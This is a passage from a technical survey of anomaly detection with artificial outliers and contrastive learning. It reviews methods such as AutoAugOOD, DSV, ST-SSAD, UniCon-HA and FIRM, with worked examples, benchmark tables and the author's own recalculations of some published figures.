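GCOS had the highest average, at 93.5%, compared with 92.0% for NCIS. VOS lowered the score on MVTec AD by more than 14 points, and Dream-OOD lowered the score on dog breeds by more than nine. GCOS outperformed training without outliers in all four tests, though by less than one point on MVTec AD.

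### Changing the object but keeping the style

Even a realistic generated image can differ from the normal data in lighting, background or color. A detector can use this difference in style as a shortcut, just as it can use an artifact. It may then reject a normal object photographed in new conditions and accept an anomaly in familiar ones. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection Under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by distorting only the main object in each normal image.

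To find the object, they use Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that most influence a pretrained network. They compute one map for the image and another for a lightly altered copy, then multiply the two so that only regions important in both remain. They apply two strong distortions, such as elastic warping, only to the most important region. This region covers between 20% and 50% of the image, which limits how much the outlier can differ from the original. The method needs no class labels.

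The distorted images serve as negatives in a contrastive loss between two networks. The teacher is a fixed, pretrained encoder with a small trainable layer that classifies images as normal or distorted. The student starts from random weights. Let $s(x)$ and $t(x)$ be their outputs for a normal image, $x^+$ a second augmented view of it, and $G(x)$ its distorted copy. The loss for one view is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(s(x),\,t(x))/\gamma} + e^{\cos(s(x),\,t(x^+))/\gamma}}{\sum_{x'}\big(e^{\cos(s(x),\,t(x'))/\gamma} + e^{\cos(s(G(x)),\,t(x'))/\gamma}\big)},$$

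where $\gamma$ is the temperature and $x'$ runs over all views in the batch, normal and distorted. A second term swaps the roles of student and teacher. Training teaches the student to match the teacher on normal images and to disagree with it on distorted ones, so their disagreement is the anomaly score. As written, the sum also includes other normal images, so some class collision remains.

In one test, the normal training images showed German streets from the Cityscapes dataset. The method scored 92.9% on similar streets and 84.2% on streets from the video game GTA5, where the best earlier detector scored 70.5%. Across 12 pairs of datasets, it averaged 88.3% on images in the same style as the training data and 76.6% on images in a new style. The best earlier averages were 83.2% and 63.9%.

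Mirzaei and colleagues also kept the two networks and replaced only the source of the outliers. These are averages over seven of the pairs:

| Source of outliers | Familiar style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 69.6% | 55.9% |
| Early-stopped diffusion | 79.9% | 64.3% |
| Dream-OOD | 81.6% | 66.0% |
| CutPaste | 85.6% | 69.1% |
| Distorted main object | 90.9% | 79.9% |

CutPaste, which moves a patch within an image, outperformed both diffusion methods, probably because it also preserves the style. The comparison somewhat favors the new method because the other outliers were designed for different detectors. Early-stopped diffusion, for example, scored 74.0% on MVTec AD here but 86.4% in its original detector. For MVTec AD and the similar dataset VisA, the new style also consisted of light changes to the background, and training already included light alterations of the whole image.

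Distorting an object can't imitate every kind of anomaly. For example, a warped sparrow doesn't look much like a duck. In a test with land birds as normal and water birds as anomalies, the method scored 76.5% on familiar backgrounds and 74.0% on new ones. Transformaly, which uses no artificial outliers, scored 81.0% and 79.3%.

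## Matching artificial outliers to real ones without having seen any (2022–2026)

A distorted image of a sparrow is useful as an artificial outlier only if the real anomalies differ from sparrows in a similar way. Yoo and colleagues tested this in 420 detection tasks, varying both the artificial outliers and the anomalies. They found that a good match between the two improves detection, while a poor match can make a detector worse than one trained on normal images alone. Getting a good match is difficult in practice because users have to choose the artificial outliers before they have seen the anomalies.

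### The 420-task study

Yoo and colleagues trained three detectors that use transformed images in different ways. The denoising autoencoder receives a transformed image and learns to restore the original. If $f$ is the network and $a$ the transformation, it minimizes

$$\sum_x \|f(a(x)) - x\|^2.$$

At test time it receives the image as it is, and the anomaly score is the size of the change it makes. DeepSAD extends Deep SVDD by pulling normal images towards a center $c$ and pushing transformed ones away:

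$$\sum_x \Big(\|f(x)-c\| + \frac{1}{\|f(a(x))-c\|}\Big).$$

Its score is the squared distance from $c$. The augmentation predictor is Golan and El-Yaniv's classifier, which learns to recognize the transformation.

Without the transformation, the denoising autoencoder becomes an ordinary autoencoder and DeepSAD becomes Deep SVDD. Comparing each method with this baseline shows whether the artificial outliers helped, but the augmentation predictor has no such baseline.

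The study covered 13 transformations. Some were geometric, such as rotations, crops and upside-down flips. Others erased or pasted a patch (CutOut and CutPaste), blurred the image, added noise or changed the colors.

In 360 tasks, the anomalies were natural images from a different class than the normal ones. These tasks covered every pairing of a normal class with an anomalous one within CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten digits and house numbers. In the other 60, Yoo and colleagues made the anomalies by erasing patches, flipping images or inverting colors in CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, so the artificial outliers could match the anomalies exactly.

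The table gives mean AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for the denoising autoencoder, DeepSAD and the augmentation predictor, in that order:

| Transformation in training | Anomalies: erased patches | Anomalies: flips | Anomalies: inverted colors | Anomalies: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patches | 97.4 / 99.9 / 79.7 | 59.3 / 58.0 / 50.3 | 65.4 / 55.6 / 50.8 | 60.4 / 59.2 / 50.5 |
| Flips | 77.1 / 72.7 / 63.9 | 86.5 / 87.6 / 95.9 | 77.2 / 73.1 / 83.6 | 69.1 / 69.1 / 78.0 |
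| Inverted colors | 74.6 / 67.4 / 64.5 | 66.3 / 65.9 / 71.7 | 97.0 / 97.3 / 99.4 | 69.0 / 69.5 / 75.3 |
| Rotation, flip and shift | 81.3 / 93.8 / 76.0 | 72.6 / 75.8 / 94.4 | 72.4 / 69.9 / 88.1 | 62.1 / 68.2 / 86.3 |

All three detectors were best at finding each kind of artificial anomaly when they were trained on the transformation that produced it. In one example from Yoo and colleagues, a detector trained on flips found flipped images with an AUROC of 98%, while one trained on erased patches reached 67%. When the anomalies were images from other classes, no single transformation was best for all three detectors.

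Yoo and colleagues concede that this finding may seem obvious, but it is less obvious that a poor match does harm. When the anomalies were images with erased patches, nine of the 13 transformations made the autoencoder significantly worse, and only the three that altered a patch helped. Transformations also did harm with natural anomalies. On handwritten digits, nine made Deep SVDD worse and only rotation clearly helped. Across the four datasets, geometric transformations generally worked best, while blurring and color changes lowered the scores of both models.

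The right kind of transformation can also fail if its strength is wrong. In the erased-patch anomalies, the patch was on average 19% as wide as the image. Training with patches up to 40% as wide as the image improved the autoencoder, 50% made no clear difference, and 60% or more made it worse. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the autoencoder tests with 16 settings, the ranking of transformations on natural anomalies hardly changed, so it probably doesn't depend on one particular configuration.

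In a test on images of house numbers, 6 was the normal digit and 9 was the anomaly, so rotated 6s resembled the real outliers. An ordinary autoencoder reproduced both digits well and had an AUROC of 54.9%. An autoencoder trained to undo rotations turned the 9s into 6s. This large change gave the 9s high anomaly scores, and AUROC rose to 90.3%.

The evidence is weaker for natural anomalies because no known transformation turns a dog into a truck. Yoo and colleagues estimated the match by measuring the distance between transformed normal images and real anomalies in the features of a pretrained network. Averaged over the four datasets, rotated images were the closest to the anomalies and images with added noise were the farthest, which broadly agrees with the detection results. On CIFAR-10, however, unchanged normal images were about as close to the anomalies as rotated ones (0.265 against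 0.267), so this distance can't explain why rotation helps there.

### Better at birds, worse at trucks

Average detection can improve even as detection of some anomalies gets worse. With airplanes as the normal class, adding rotated airplanes to Deep SVDD's training raised its mean AUROC on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. The model got better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which it had detected easily before.

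Yoo and colleagues attribute this to backgrounds. Photographs of cars and trucks usually show the ground, so even a detector trained without artificial outliers can distinguish them from airplanes. Rotated airplanes still have sky around them, and training on them teaches the detector to reject other things that appear against the sky, such as birds. This fits the results for birds, cars and trucks, but it doesn't clearly explain the results for frogs and deer, which rarely appear against the sky. The denoising autoencoder showed a similar but smaller bias.

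Real anomalies can cause the same problem when they are unrepresentative. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021), Ye, Chen and Zheng studied detectors trained on a few known anomalies of only some types. According to Yoo and colleagues' summary, such a detector makes fewer errors on those types but more on others, including some that a detector trained without anomalies would catch easily. Adding photographs of scratches to a factory's training data could therefore make its detector worse at finding dents.

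None of the three detectors in the 420-task study uses a contrastive loss, so the finding extends to methods such as CSI only by analogy. The most direct evidence is CSI's result on textures, where rotated negatives made detection worse and noisy ones improved it, but that experiment used only one pair of datasets.

### The charge of cherry-picking

Yoo and colleagues accuse researchers of cherry-picking their artificial outliers, which makes self-supervised detection look more successful than it is. In ordinary classification, researchers can use labeled validation data to make this kind of choice, but unsupervised detection has no labeled anomalies. Many papers still use different artificial outliers for different test sets without explaining how a user could make the same choice without labels.

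In *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022), Ding, Pang and Shen compared three transformations and two outside datasets as sources of outliers and found large differences between them. When comparing their method with others, they used the transformation that had done best, except on three medical datasets, where they took the outliers from another medical dataset.

This evidence shows that the artificial outliers often suited the test, but not how much each published score would fall if they were chosen without seeing the real ones. The drop could be large. In *DSV*, Yoo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a detector on carpets with erased patches as outliers, and changing only the size of the patch moved its AUROC from 24.2% to 81.5%.

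The problem also affects data other than images. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, report that many recent studies of anomaly detection in graphs used labels to choose their settings. They experimented with ten detection algorithms and propose choosing the settings by an internal measure that needs no labels.

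### Learning or choosing transformations from normal data alone

One response is to let the detector learn its own transformations. In *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (2021), Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues introduced NeuTraL AD, which suits time series and tables because it doesn't need a person to find an equivalent of rotation. It trains $K$ small networks $T_1, \dots, T_K$, each of which transforms the input, together with an encoder. If $z$ is the embedding of the original sample, $z_k$ the embedding of its $k$-th transformed version, and $\tau$ the temperature, the loss is

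$$\ell(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\frac{e^{\cos(z_k,z)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z_k,z)/\tau} + \sum_{l\neq k} e^{\cos(z_k,z_l)/\tau}}.$$

Each transformed version of a sample has the original as its positive and the other transformed versions as its negatives. The transformations must therefore preserve something of the original while differing from one another. Normal samples are never negatives for one another, which avoids class collision.

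The loss also serves as the anomaly score. In an example with three transformations and a temperature of 0.5, each transformed version of a normal sample has a similarity of 0.6 to the original and 0.2 to each of the other versions, and contributes 0.64 to the loss. For an anomaly whose similarities are all 0.3, each version contributes 1.10, so the anomaly gets a higher score.

NeuTraL AD makes no explicit assumption about the anomalies, but it still depends on how the networks generalize. Training makes the transformed versions of normal samples easy to tell apart, but doesn't ensure that those of an anomaly will be hard to tell apart.

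Another response is to choose from a list. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, introduced AutoAugOOD, which chooses negatives for a contrastive loss. Its eight candidates include rotation, shuffled pieces, CutPaste, noise, and MixUp, which blends two images. The selection has four steps:

1. Apply each transformation to the normal training images.
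2. Extract features with CLIP and reduce each image's features to a single number.
3. Measure how much the distribution of these numbers differs between the transformed and original images, using a symmetric version of the KL divergence.
4. Turn the differences into probabilities with a softmax, so that transformations that change the images more have a higher chance of selection.

During training, the method draws a random number of transformations with these probabilities and applies them one after another. Seen from above, a rotated bottle may look much like any other bottle, so rotation should get a low probability for bottles and a higher one for cars.

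The contrastive loss for an anchor $z_i$ with positive $z_{i^+}$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_{i^+}}}{e^{z_i\cdot z_{i^+}} + \sum_{n} e^{z_i\cdot z_n}},$$

where $n$ runs over transformed views of the other images in the batch. Untransformed normal images never serve as negatives, so this loss also avoids class collision. A second loss trains a classifier to separate normal images from transformed ones. The final score combines the classifier's output with the cosine similarity to the nearest training image.

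Like CSI's OOD-ness, this selection rule favors transformations that move images far from the normal data, with no upper limit on the distance. Yet Mirzaei and colleagues themselves argue that artificial outliers should not be too far away. In their model, the normal data follow a bell curve centered at 0, the artificial outliers follow another, and a classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two centers. Suppose the real anomalies are centered at 4 and all three curves have a standard deviation of 1. With artificial outliers also at 4, the boundary is at 2 and the classifier misses 2.3% of the anomalies. With artificial outliers at 6 it misses 15.9%, and at 8 it misses half.

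This argument applies to a detector with a fixed threshold, but it doesn't explain differences in AUROC. In the model, moving the artificial outliers farther out in the same direction moves the boundary without changing the order of the scores, and AUROC depends only on that order. The order would change only if the outliers lay in a different direction from the normal data.

In experiments with a network pretrained on ImageNet, Mirzaei and colleagues kept the rest of the method and changed only the negatives:

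| Source of negatives | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | MVTec AD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 91.4% | 59.4% | 82.2% |
| Rotation | 98.5% | 87.9% | 64.3% | 83.6% |
| CutPaste | 98.6% | 83.9% | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| MixUp | 94.1% | 93.6% | 69.8% | 85.8% |
| Early-stopped diffusion | 96.9% | 83.0% | 63.1% | 81.0% |
| AutoAugOOD | 99.0% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 97.3% |

The published table gives means of 77.2% for no negatives and 83.6% for CutPaste, which do not match the three scores, so both are recalculated here. The correction reduces AutoAugOOD's lead over the best fixed choice from 11.5 points to 4.8. The method also beats the best fixed choice for each dataset, by 0.4, 3.3 and 0.9 points. Choosing a single transformation for each dataset could at most have equaled the best fixed scores, so the gain must come from mixing several.

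Across ten datasets of everyday, industrial and medical images, the full method averaged 92.2% with pretraining, compared with 85.8% for the best earlier detector. Trained from random weights, it averaged 92.5%, about ten points more than CSI. On MVTec AD, it scored 95.3% and CSI scored 65.6%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the method uses a larger network than CSI's original ResNet-18 and chooses its transformations with CLIP, which was trained on outside images.

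The classification loss contributed more to these results than the contrastive loss. Alone, it reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 82.0% on MVTec AD, compared with 76.4% and 61.0% for the contrastive loss alone. The two together reached 96.6% and 95.8%. Using only the classifier's output, without comparing test images to the training images, came within half a point of the full method on both datasets. The contrastive loss therefore helped mostly by improving the encoder, as in CSI, and mainly on defects.

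When all of CIFAR-100 was treated as normal and unlabeled, AutoAugOOD detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 72.5%, compared with 56.2% for CSI. It did much worse than CSI on images of house numbers, with 83.3% against 97.8%. No single set of candidates suited every kind of anomaly.

### Checking the match against unlabeled data

A method can estimate the match between artificial and real outliers more directly if it has access to its test data, which contain unlabeled anomalies. DSV (discordance and separability validation) uses these data to choose among detectors already trained with different artificial outliers.

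DSV compares three groups of embeddings: normal training images $Z_{\text{trn}}$, artificial outliers $Z_{\text{aug}}$ and unlabeled test images $Z_{\text{test}}$. Let $d(A,B)$ be the average distance between a point in $A$ and a point in $B$. One quantity, which approximates discordance, measures how far the test images are from the other two groups:

$$L_{\text{dis}} = \frac{d(Z_{\text{trn}}\cup Z_{\text{aug}},\, Z_{\text{test}})}{d(Z_{\text{trn}}, Z_{\text{aug}})}.$$

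It is low when the real anomalies lie on the line between the normal images and the artificial outliers. It can't show where on that line they are. For this, DSV computes $L_{\text{sep}}$, the standard deviation of the test images' positions along the line, again divided by $d(Z_{\text{trn}}, Z_{\text{aug}})$. The combined criterion, which should be as low as possible, is

$$L_{\text{DSV}} = L_{\text{dis}} - \frac{\min(L_{\text{sep}},\, 1/2)}{L_{\text{dis}}}.$$

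For example, put all normal images at one point and all artificial outliers at another, 10 units away. Half of the test images are normal and half are anomalies:

| Position of the real anomalies | $L_{\text{dis}}$ | $L_{\text{sep}}$ | $L_{\text{DSV}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point as the artificial outliers | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Halfway between normal images and outliers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
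| 10 units from normal, at a right angle to the line | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.85 |

With "min" in the formula, the criterion ranks the perfect match first. The published formula has "max", which would give the perfect match and the halfway case the same value, −0.50. It would also contradict the paper's explanation that a higher $L_{\text{sep}}$ is better until it reaches one half.

The limit of one half depends on the share $\gamma$ of anomalies in the test data. If the match is perfect, $L_{\text{sep}}$ equals $\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$ in this simplified case, which is 0.5 when half the images are anomalies and about 0.1 when 1% are. With so few anomalies, both quantities also depend mostly on the normal images, so random variation among those images could hide the signal.

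Yoo and colleagues tested DSV on the 15 product categories of MVTec AD and six kinds of metal part. For each of four ways of altering a patch, they trained detectors with 17 patch sizes. The table compares the average AUROC over all sizes, the result of varying the size at random, and the result of DSV's choice:

| Content of the patch | Average over sizes | Size varied at random | Chosen by DSV |
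|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| Average color | 73.9% | 81.7% | 80.6% |
| Black with a soft edge | 74.3% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| A patch from elsewhere in the image | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.4% |

DSV improved on the average size by 7 to 10 points. Varying the size at random takes much less compute, and it came close to DSV in some cases and did slightly better with average-colored patches. DSV has to train every candidate to compare them, and the number of candidates multiplies with each additional setting.

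### Adjusting the outliers during training

*End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2025) avoids training every candidate by adjusting the outliers while the detector is learning. Its method, ST-SSAD, alternates between training the detector to separate normal images from artificial outliers and changing the outliers to match unlabeled validation images, which include real anomalies.

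The matching step first centers all the embeddings and scales them to a fixed overall spread, so that the method can't reduce the distances just by shrinking everything. Up to a constant factor, it then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{2|Z_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{z\in Z_{\text{val}}}\big(\|z-\mu_{\text{trn}}\| + \|z-\mu_{\text{aug}}\|\big),$$

where $\mu_{\text{trn}}$ and $\mu_{\text{aug}}$ are the average embeddings of the normal images and the artificial outliers. For the three arrangements in the DSV example, this loss is 1.00, 1.21 and 1.39, so it also prefers the perfect match.

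To follow the slope of this loss, ST-SSAD needs a transformation that changes smoothly with its settings. Cutting out a rectangle doesn't, because each pixel is either inside or outside. ST-SSAD instead darkens a soft-edged spot. At position $g$, it subtracts

$$p(g) = \exp\big(-(g-\mu)^\top (LL^\top)^{-1}(g-\mu)\big)$$

from the pixel's brightness, where $\mu$ is a randomly placed center and the matrix $L$ sets the spot's size, proportions and angle. For new kinds of object, the adjustable transformation is rotation, and the setting is the angle.

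Changing the spot also changes the detector that trains on it, so ST-SSAD calculates how the next training step would differ. Because the result can depend on the starting point, the method runs from four starting points and keeps the run in which the validation images' anomaly scores vary most. A large variance suggests that the detector has separated the images into two groups.

In a demonstration on carpets, Yoo and colleagues created 25 kinds of artificial defect with different sizes and proportions. ST-SSAD approximately recovered those sizes and proportions from unlabeled images. This was an easy test, since the defects were made with the same formula that ST-SSAD uses to generate its outliers.

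They then tested the method on 23 types of real defect in cables, carpets, grids and tiles, one type at a time. ST-SSAD had the best score on nine of them. Its mean AUROC, calculated from the published scores, was 72.2%, compared with 68.4% when the spot's settings changed at random during training. That difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.07$).

The results varied greatly with the defect, since adjusting the settings can't fix a transformation of the wrong kind. ST-SSAD reached 99.8% on missing cables and 97.4% on gray strokes across tiles. On oil stains it scored 55.4%, while random settings scored 83.7%. Oil makes a tile brighter, but the transformation can only make it darker. The transformation also can't imitate a long, thin thread on a carpet. On metal contamination in carpets, ST-SSAD scored 7.6%, so it rated almost every contaminated carpet as more normal than the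 flawless ones. Deep SVDD, which uses no artificial outliers, scored 73.9%.

ST-SSAD's gains were clearer on house numbers. Each test used 2 or 6 as the normal digit and one other digit as the anomaly. ST-SSAD averaged 80.6% over the 18 pairs, compared with 71.4% for random angles, and did better on 16 of them. With 6 as normal and 9 as the anomaly, it learned to rotate the images by 180 degrees and reached 94.4%.

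Both DSV and ST-SSAD solve only part of the original problem, because they tune the detector to unlabeled anomalies already in the available data. That suits a company with a large archive of uninspected photographs. It doesn't prepare the detector for kinds of defect that first appear later, and tuning to the old kinds could even add the bias that Ye, Chen and Zheng described. Testing one defect type at a time also makes the task easier, because a single shape has to match only one kind of anomaly.

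### Cells without an upright position

Cells on a microscope slide, like textures, have no upright position, so rotated copies can't serve as outliers. *Needle in a Haystack* (Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues, 2026) adapted DROC to search for rare abnormal cells. It instead made artificial outliers by cropping and enlarging the center of each image, changing its colors, and warping it in two ways.

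The original DROC also uses transformed copies as anchors with their own positives, and includes them to occupy space on the sphere. This version uses the distorted cells only as negatives. They stand in for abnormal cells, so it matters more how closely they resemble real abnormal cells.

One test used bone marrow cells. The normal class was lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and the abnormal group combined seven rarer categories. Chatterjee and colleagues trained the detectors on 9,185 normal images and asked each to pick the 400 most suspicious cells from a test set with 7,873 normal ones. They imagined a specialist reviewing such a shortlist instead of a whole slide, which can contain 100,000 cells. The table shows how many abnormal cells reached the shortlist on average, together with the number that a random selection would be expected to contain:

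| Abnormal cells in the test set | Random selection | DROC | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 396 | 19.2 | 11.0 | 49.0 |
| 198 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 24.1 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

DROC did no better than chance at any of these levels, and clearly worse than chance when abnormal cells were more common. Chatterjee and colleagues still call it competitive when abnormal cells are extremely rare. At their lowest levels, with two or four abnormal cells in the test set, every method found fewer than one on average, so those results can't distinguish the methods. A classifier trained on labels for individual cells found 223 of the 396, so the images contain enough information to do much better.

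Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that poorly chosen distortions can make real abnormalities harder to separate from unusual normal cells, and they recommend designing distortions around the staining and shape of cells. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't train the same encoder without distorted cells, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the distortions.

Other differences could also have contributed. Deep SVDD had a pretrained autoencoder, several training runs averaged together and multiple views of each test cell. DROC used an unusually high temperature of 2. At that temperature, a negative pointing in the opposite direction from the anchor still gets 37% of the weight of one pointing in the same direction, so the loss barely concentrates on similar cells.

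DROC did better on brush samples from the mouth, where the detectors had about 640,000 normal training images. No labels existed for individual cells, so a cytologist and a cytotechnologist reviewed each detector's 100 most suspicious cells from each of four cancerous samples. The cytologist marked 29 of DROC's 400 cells as suspicious and 31 of Deep SVDD's. The cytotechnologist marked 102 of DROC's and 137 of Deep SVDD's. They often disagreed. On one sample, the cytologist marked two of DROC's cells and the cytotechnologist marked 65.

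## Which samples attract, which repel, and how training collapses (2023–2025)

Well-chosen outliers can still produce a bad detector if the loss handles them badly. Lunardi and colleagues trained the same network on photographs of screws, with the same kind of artificial defect, under three contrastive losses. The losses differed only in which images attract each other (the positives), yet the AUROCs were 96.7%, 72.7% and 39.8%.

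In CSI and DROC, an image attracts only its own second view, so normal images repel one another. SupCon avoids this by making all images with the same label attract each other, but the user must then choose labels for the outliers.

### Attraction among normal images only

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unilaterally Aggregated Contrastive Learning with Hierarchical Augmentation for Anomaly Detection*, applied different rules to normal images and outliers. Their method, UniCon-HA, treats all normal images as one class and each outlier as a class of its own. If $N$ is the set of normal views in the batch, the positives of anchor $i$ are

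$$P(i) = \begin{cases} N \setminus \{i\} & \text{if } i \text{ is normal,} \\ \{i^+\} & \text{if } i \text{ is an outlier.}\end{cases}$$

The outliers are copies of the training images rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so they outnumber the normal images three to one. The loss is the SupCon formula, with different positives for normal images and outliers. An upright dog attracts every other upright dog in the batch, while a rotated dog attracts only the other view of itself and repels everything else.

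Pulling all normal views together creates a new problem, because a random crop of a dog photograph may show only grass. UniCon-HA therefore gives each normal view a weight based on its similarity to the other normal views:

$$w_i = \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau_w}}{\sum_k\sum_{j\neq k} e^{z_k\cdot z_j/\tau_w}}.$$

Suppose an anchor has four positives. Three are views of dogs with a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the fourth is a view of grass with a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. With $\tau_w = 0.5$, each dog view gets a weight of 30% and the grass gets 10%. The published loss puts these weights inside the logarithm, but fixed weights there wouldn't change the relative pull of the positives. The weights have to multiply each positive's logarithm to have the effect that Wang and colleagues describe.

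UniCon-HA also applies the loss at several depths of the network. Early stages receive lightly augmented images and later stages strongly augmented ones, on the theory that the network can gather normal images more tightly if it starts with the easy cases. The test-time score is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image, without the vector length or rotation classifier that CSI uses.

On one-class CIFAR-10, UniCon-HA reached an AUROC of 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for CSI on the same type of network. It scored 92.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.6%, and 93.2% on ImageNet-30, compared with 91.6%. Wang and colleagues also trained versions with and without a rotation classifier on CIFAR-10:

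| Where normal images attract each other | Without rotation classifier | With rotation classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 92.4% | 94.3% |
| Last stage of the network | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| Last three stages | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Last three stages, with weights | 95.4% | 95.3% |

Attraction at the last stage added 2.4 points without the rotation classifier but only 0.3 with it. The two components probably have much the same effect, since a rotation classifier also encourages upright images to share features. The classifier is no longer needed once normal images attract each other.

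The choice of outliers still affected scores more than the change of loss. UniCon-HA improved on CSI by 0.6 to 2.1 points with each of five transformations, but its scores ranged from 89.8% with blurred images as outliers to 95.4% with rotated ones. On MVTec AD, it scored 89.8% with rotated patches as outliers, higher than DROC's 86.5% but lower than the 95.2% of CutPaste, whose outliers look more like defects.

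Attraction also helped when the normal data contained several unlabeled classes, even though it then pulls together images of different classes, such as ships and frogs. With ImageNet-30 as the normal data, the AUROC on Places-365 rose from 78.3% with CSI to 84.5%. Scores on textures fell slightly, from 96.9% to 96.5%.

### Four choices of positives

Lunardi and colleagues chose the same positives in 2025 for FIRM (Focused In-distribution Representation Modeling). Its formula for $P(i)$, the central idea of the loss, is equivalent to the one UniCon-HA used two years earlier. FIRM drops UniCon-HA's weights and its losses at earlier stages. The paper adds a controlled comparison of four ways to choose positives, and tests with artificial defects as well as rotations.

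- NT-Xent gives every anchor one positive, its own second view.
- SupCon uses two labels, "normal" and "outlier". Normal images attract each other, and so do all outliers.
- Rot-SupCon uses four labels, one for each rotation including upright. A dog turned by 90 degrees attracts other dogs turned by 90 degrees but repels those turned by 180.
- FIRM lets normal images attract each other, while each outlier attracts only its own second view.

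Rot-SupCon requires outliers that fall into known groups, so it usually can't be used with pasted or generated defects, or with unlabeled photographs from another dataset. FIRM only requires knowing which images are outliers.

An example batch shows how the choices differ. It contains four dog images: A and B are upright, C is rotated by 90 degrees, and D is rotated by 180 degrees. Each image has two views, which makes eight anchors. The assumed similarity is 0.8 between two views of the same image, 0.5 between A and B, and 0.2 between all other pairs. The temperature is 0.5.

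For the anchor A1, the denominator of the loss is 4.95 for A2, plus 2.72 for each view of B and 1.49 for each of the four outlier views, or 16.36 in total. For C1, it is 4.95 for C2 plus 1.49 for each of the other six views, or 13.90. The positives and losses are:

| Anchor | NT-Xent | SupCon | Rot-SupCon | FIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | A2, B1, B2 | A2, B1, B2 | A2, B1, B2 |
| B1 | B2 | B2, A1, A2 | B2, A1, A2 | B2, A1, A2 |
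| C1 | C2 | C2, D1, D2 | C2 | C2 |
| D1 | D2 | D2, C1, C2 | D2 | D2 |
| Loss for A1 | 1.19 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Loss for C1 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The anchors A2, B2, C2 and D2 follow the same pattern, with the two views of their own image swapped. Rot-SupCon and FIRM give the same result here because C and D have different rotations. If both were rotated by 90 degrees, Rot-SupCon would make them attract each other, as SupCon does.

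The losses measure different goals, so the useful comparison is the direction in which training moves the images, not the size of the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a positive's similarity is the pair's share of the denominator minus $1/|P(i)|$, all divided by $\tau$. For C1 and D1, that share is 0.107. Under FIRM, D1 is a negative, so the $1/|P(i)|$ term drops out, the slope is 0.107/0.5, or 0.21, and training pushes the two apart. Under SupCon, the slope is (0.107 − 0.333)/0.5, or −0.45, and training pulls them together about twice as hard.

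SupCon even pushes C1 slightly away from its own second view, C2, because C2 has 35.6% of the denominator. With three positives, the loss pushes away any positive whose share exceeds a third.

### Why merging the outliers causes collapse

Lunardi and colleagues argue that artificial outliers are too varied to serve as positives for one another. A scratch, a dent and a missing part are all defects but have little else in common. Treating them as positives weakens the training signal and can make the representation collapse, meaning the encoder gives very different images nearly the same embedding.

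The batch of eight views shows how this can happen. Suppose the encoder has learned to put both views of each image at exactly the same point. It could then arrange the four images in three ways:

| Arrangement on the sphere | NT-Xent | SupCon | FIRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B at one point, C and D at the opposite point | 1.12 | **1.12** | 1.12 |
| A and B at one point, C and D apart, with all three points at 120° | 0.71 | 1.71 | **0.71** |
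| All four images equally far apart | **0.35** | 2.13 | 1.24 |

These are average losses over the eight anchors, with each loss's lowest value in bold. NT-Xent is lowest when all the samples are scattered, including the two normal dogs. SupCon is lowest when the samples occupy just two points, and FIRM when the normal class is compact and the outliers are spread around it.

An encoder can reach the arrangement SupCon favors by representing only whether the dog is upright and discarding the shape of its ears, the color of its coat and everything else. The encoder then places a truck near the normal dogs if it happens to treat the truck as upright. Under FIRM, the encoder also has to tell one rotated dog from another, so it has to keep some of those details. Because the same network processes upright images, the details remain available for recognizing a truck.

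The loss values alone don't prove that a real network will collapse, since a network rarely reaches the minimum of its loss. But the detection results show a pattern that fits. Lunardi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with each loss for 2,000 epochs, using rotated copies as outliers and the cosine similarity to the nearest training image as the score. The mean AUROCs were:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, broad groups | Fashion-MNIST | Cats-vs-Dogs |
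|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT-Xent | 92.2% | 86.3% | 95.7% | 88.1% |
| SupCon | 86.5% | 80.7% | 96.4% | 58.2% |
| Rot-SupCon | 92.5% | 85.9% | 96.6% | 89.2% |
| FIRM | 93.4% | 87.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% |

On Cats-vs-Dogs, where one species is normal and the other is the anomaly, SupCon scored close to chance. Separating the outliers by rotation raised its score by 31 points with the same images and network. On CIFAR-10, SupCon scored 86.5%, slightly below the 87.9% that Tack and colleagues had reached with plain SimCLR, which uses no outliers. The training and scoring differed between these two results.

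On CIFAR-10, birds and cats account for about 70% of the gap between SupCon and Rot-SupCon. SupCon scored 65.6% on birds and 62.0% on cats, while Rot-SupCon scored 90.4% and 80.3%. On cars, SupCon reached 97.7%, within half a point of Rot-SupCon. SupCon also did better than NT-Xent on Fashion-MNIST, so merged outliers don't always cause a collapse.

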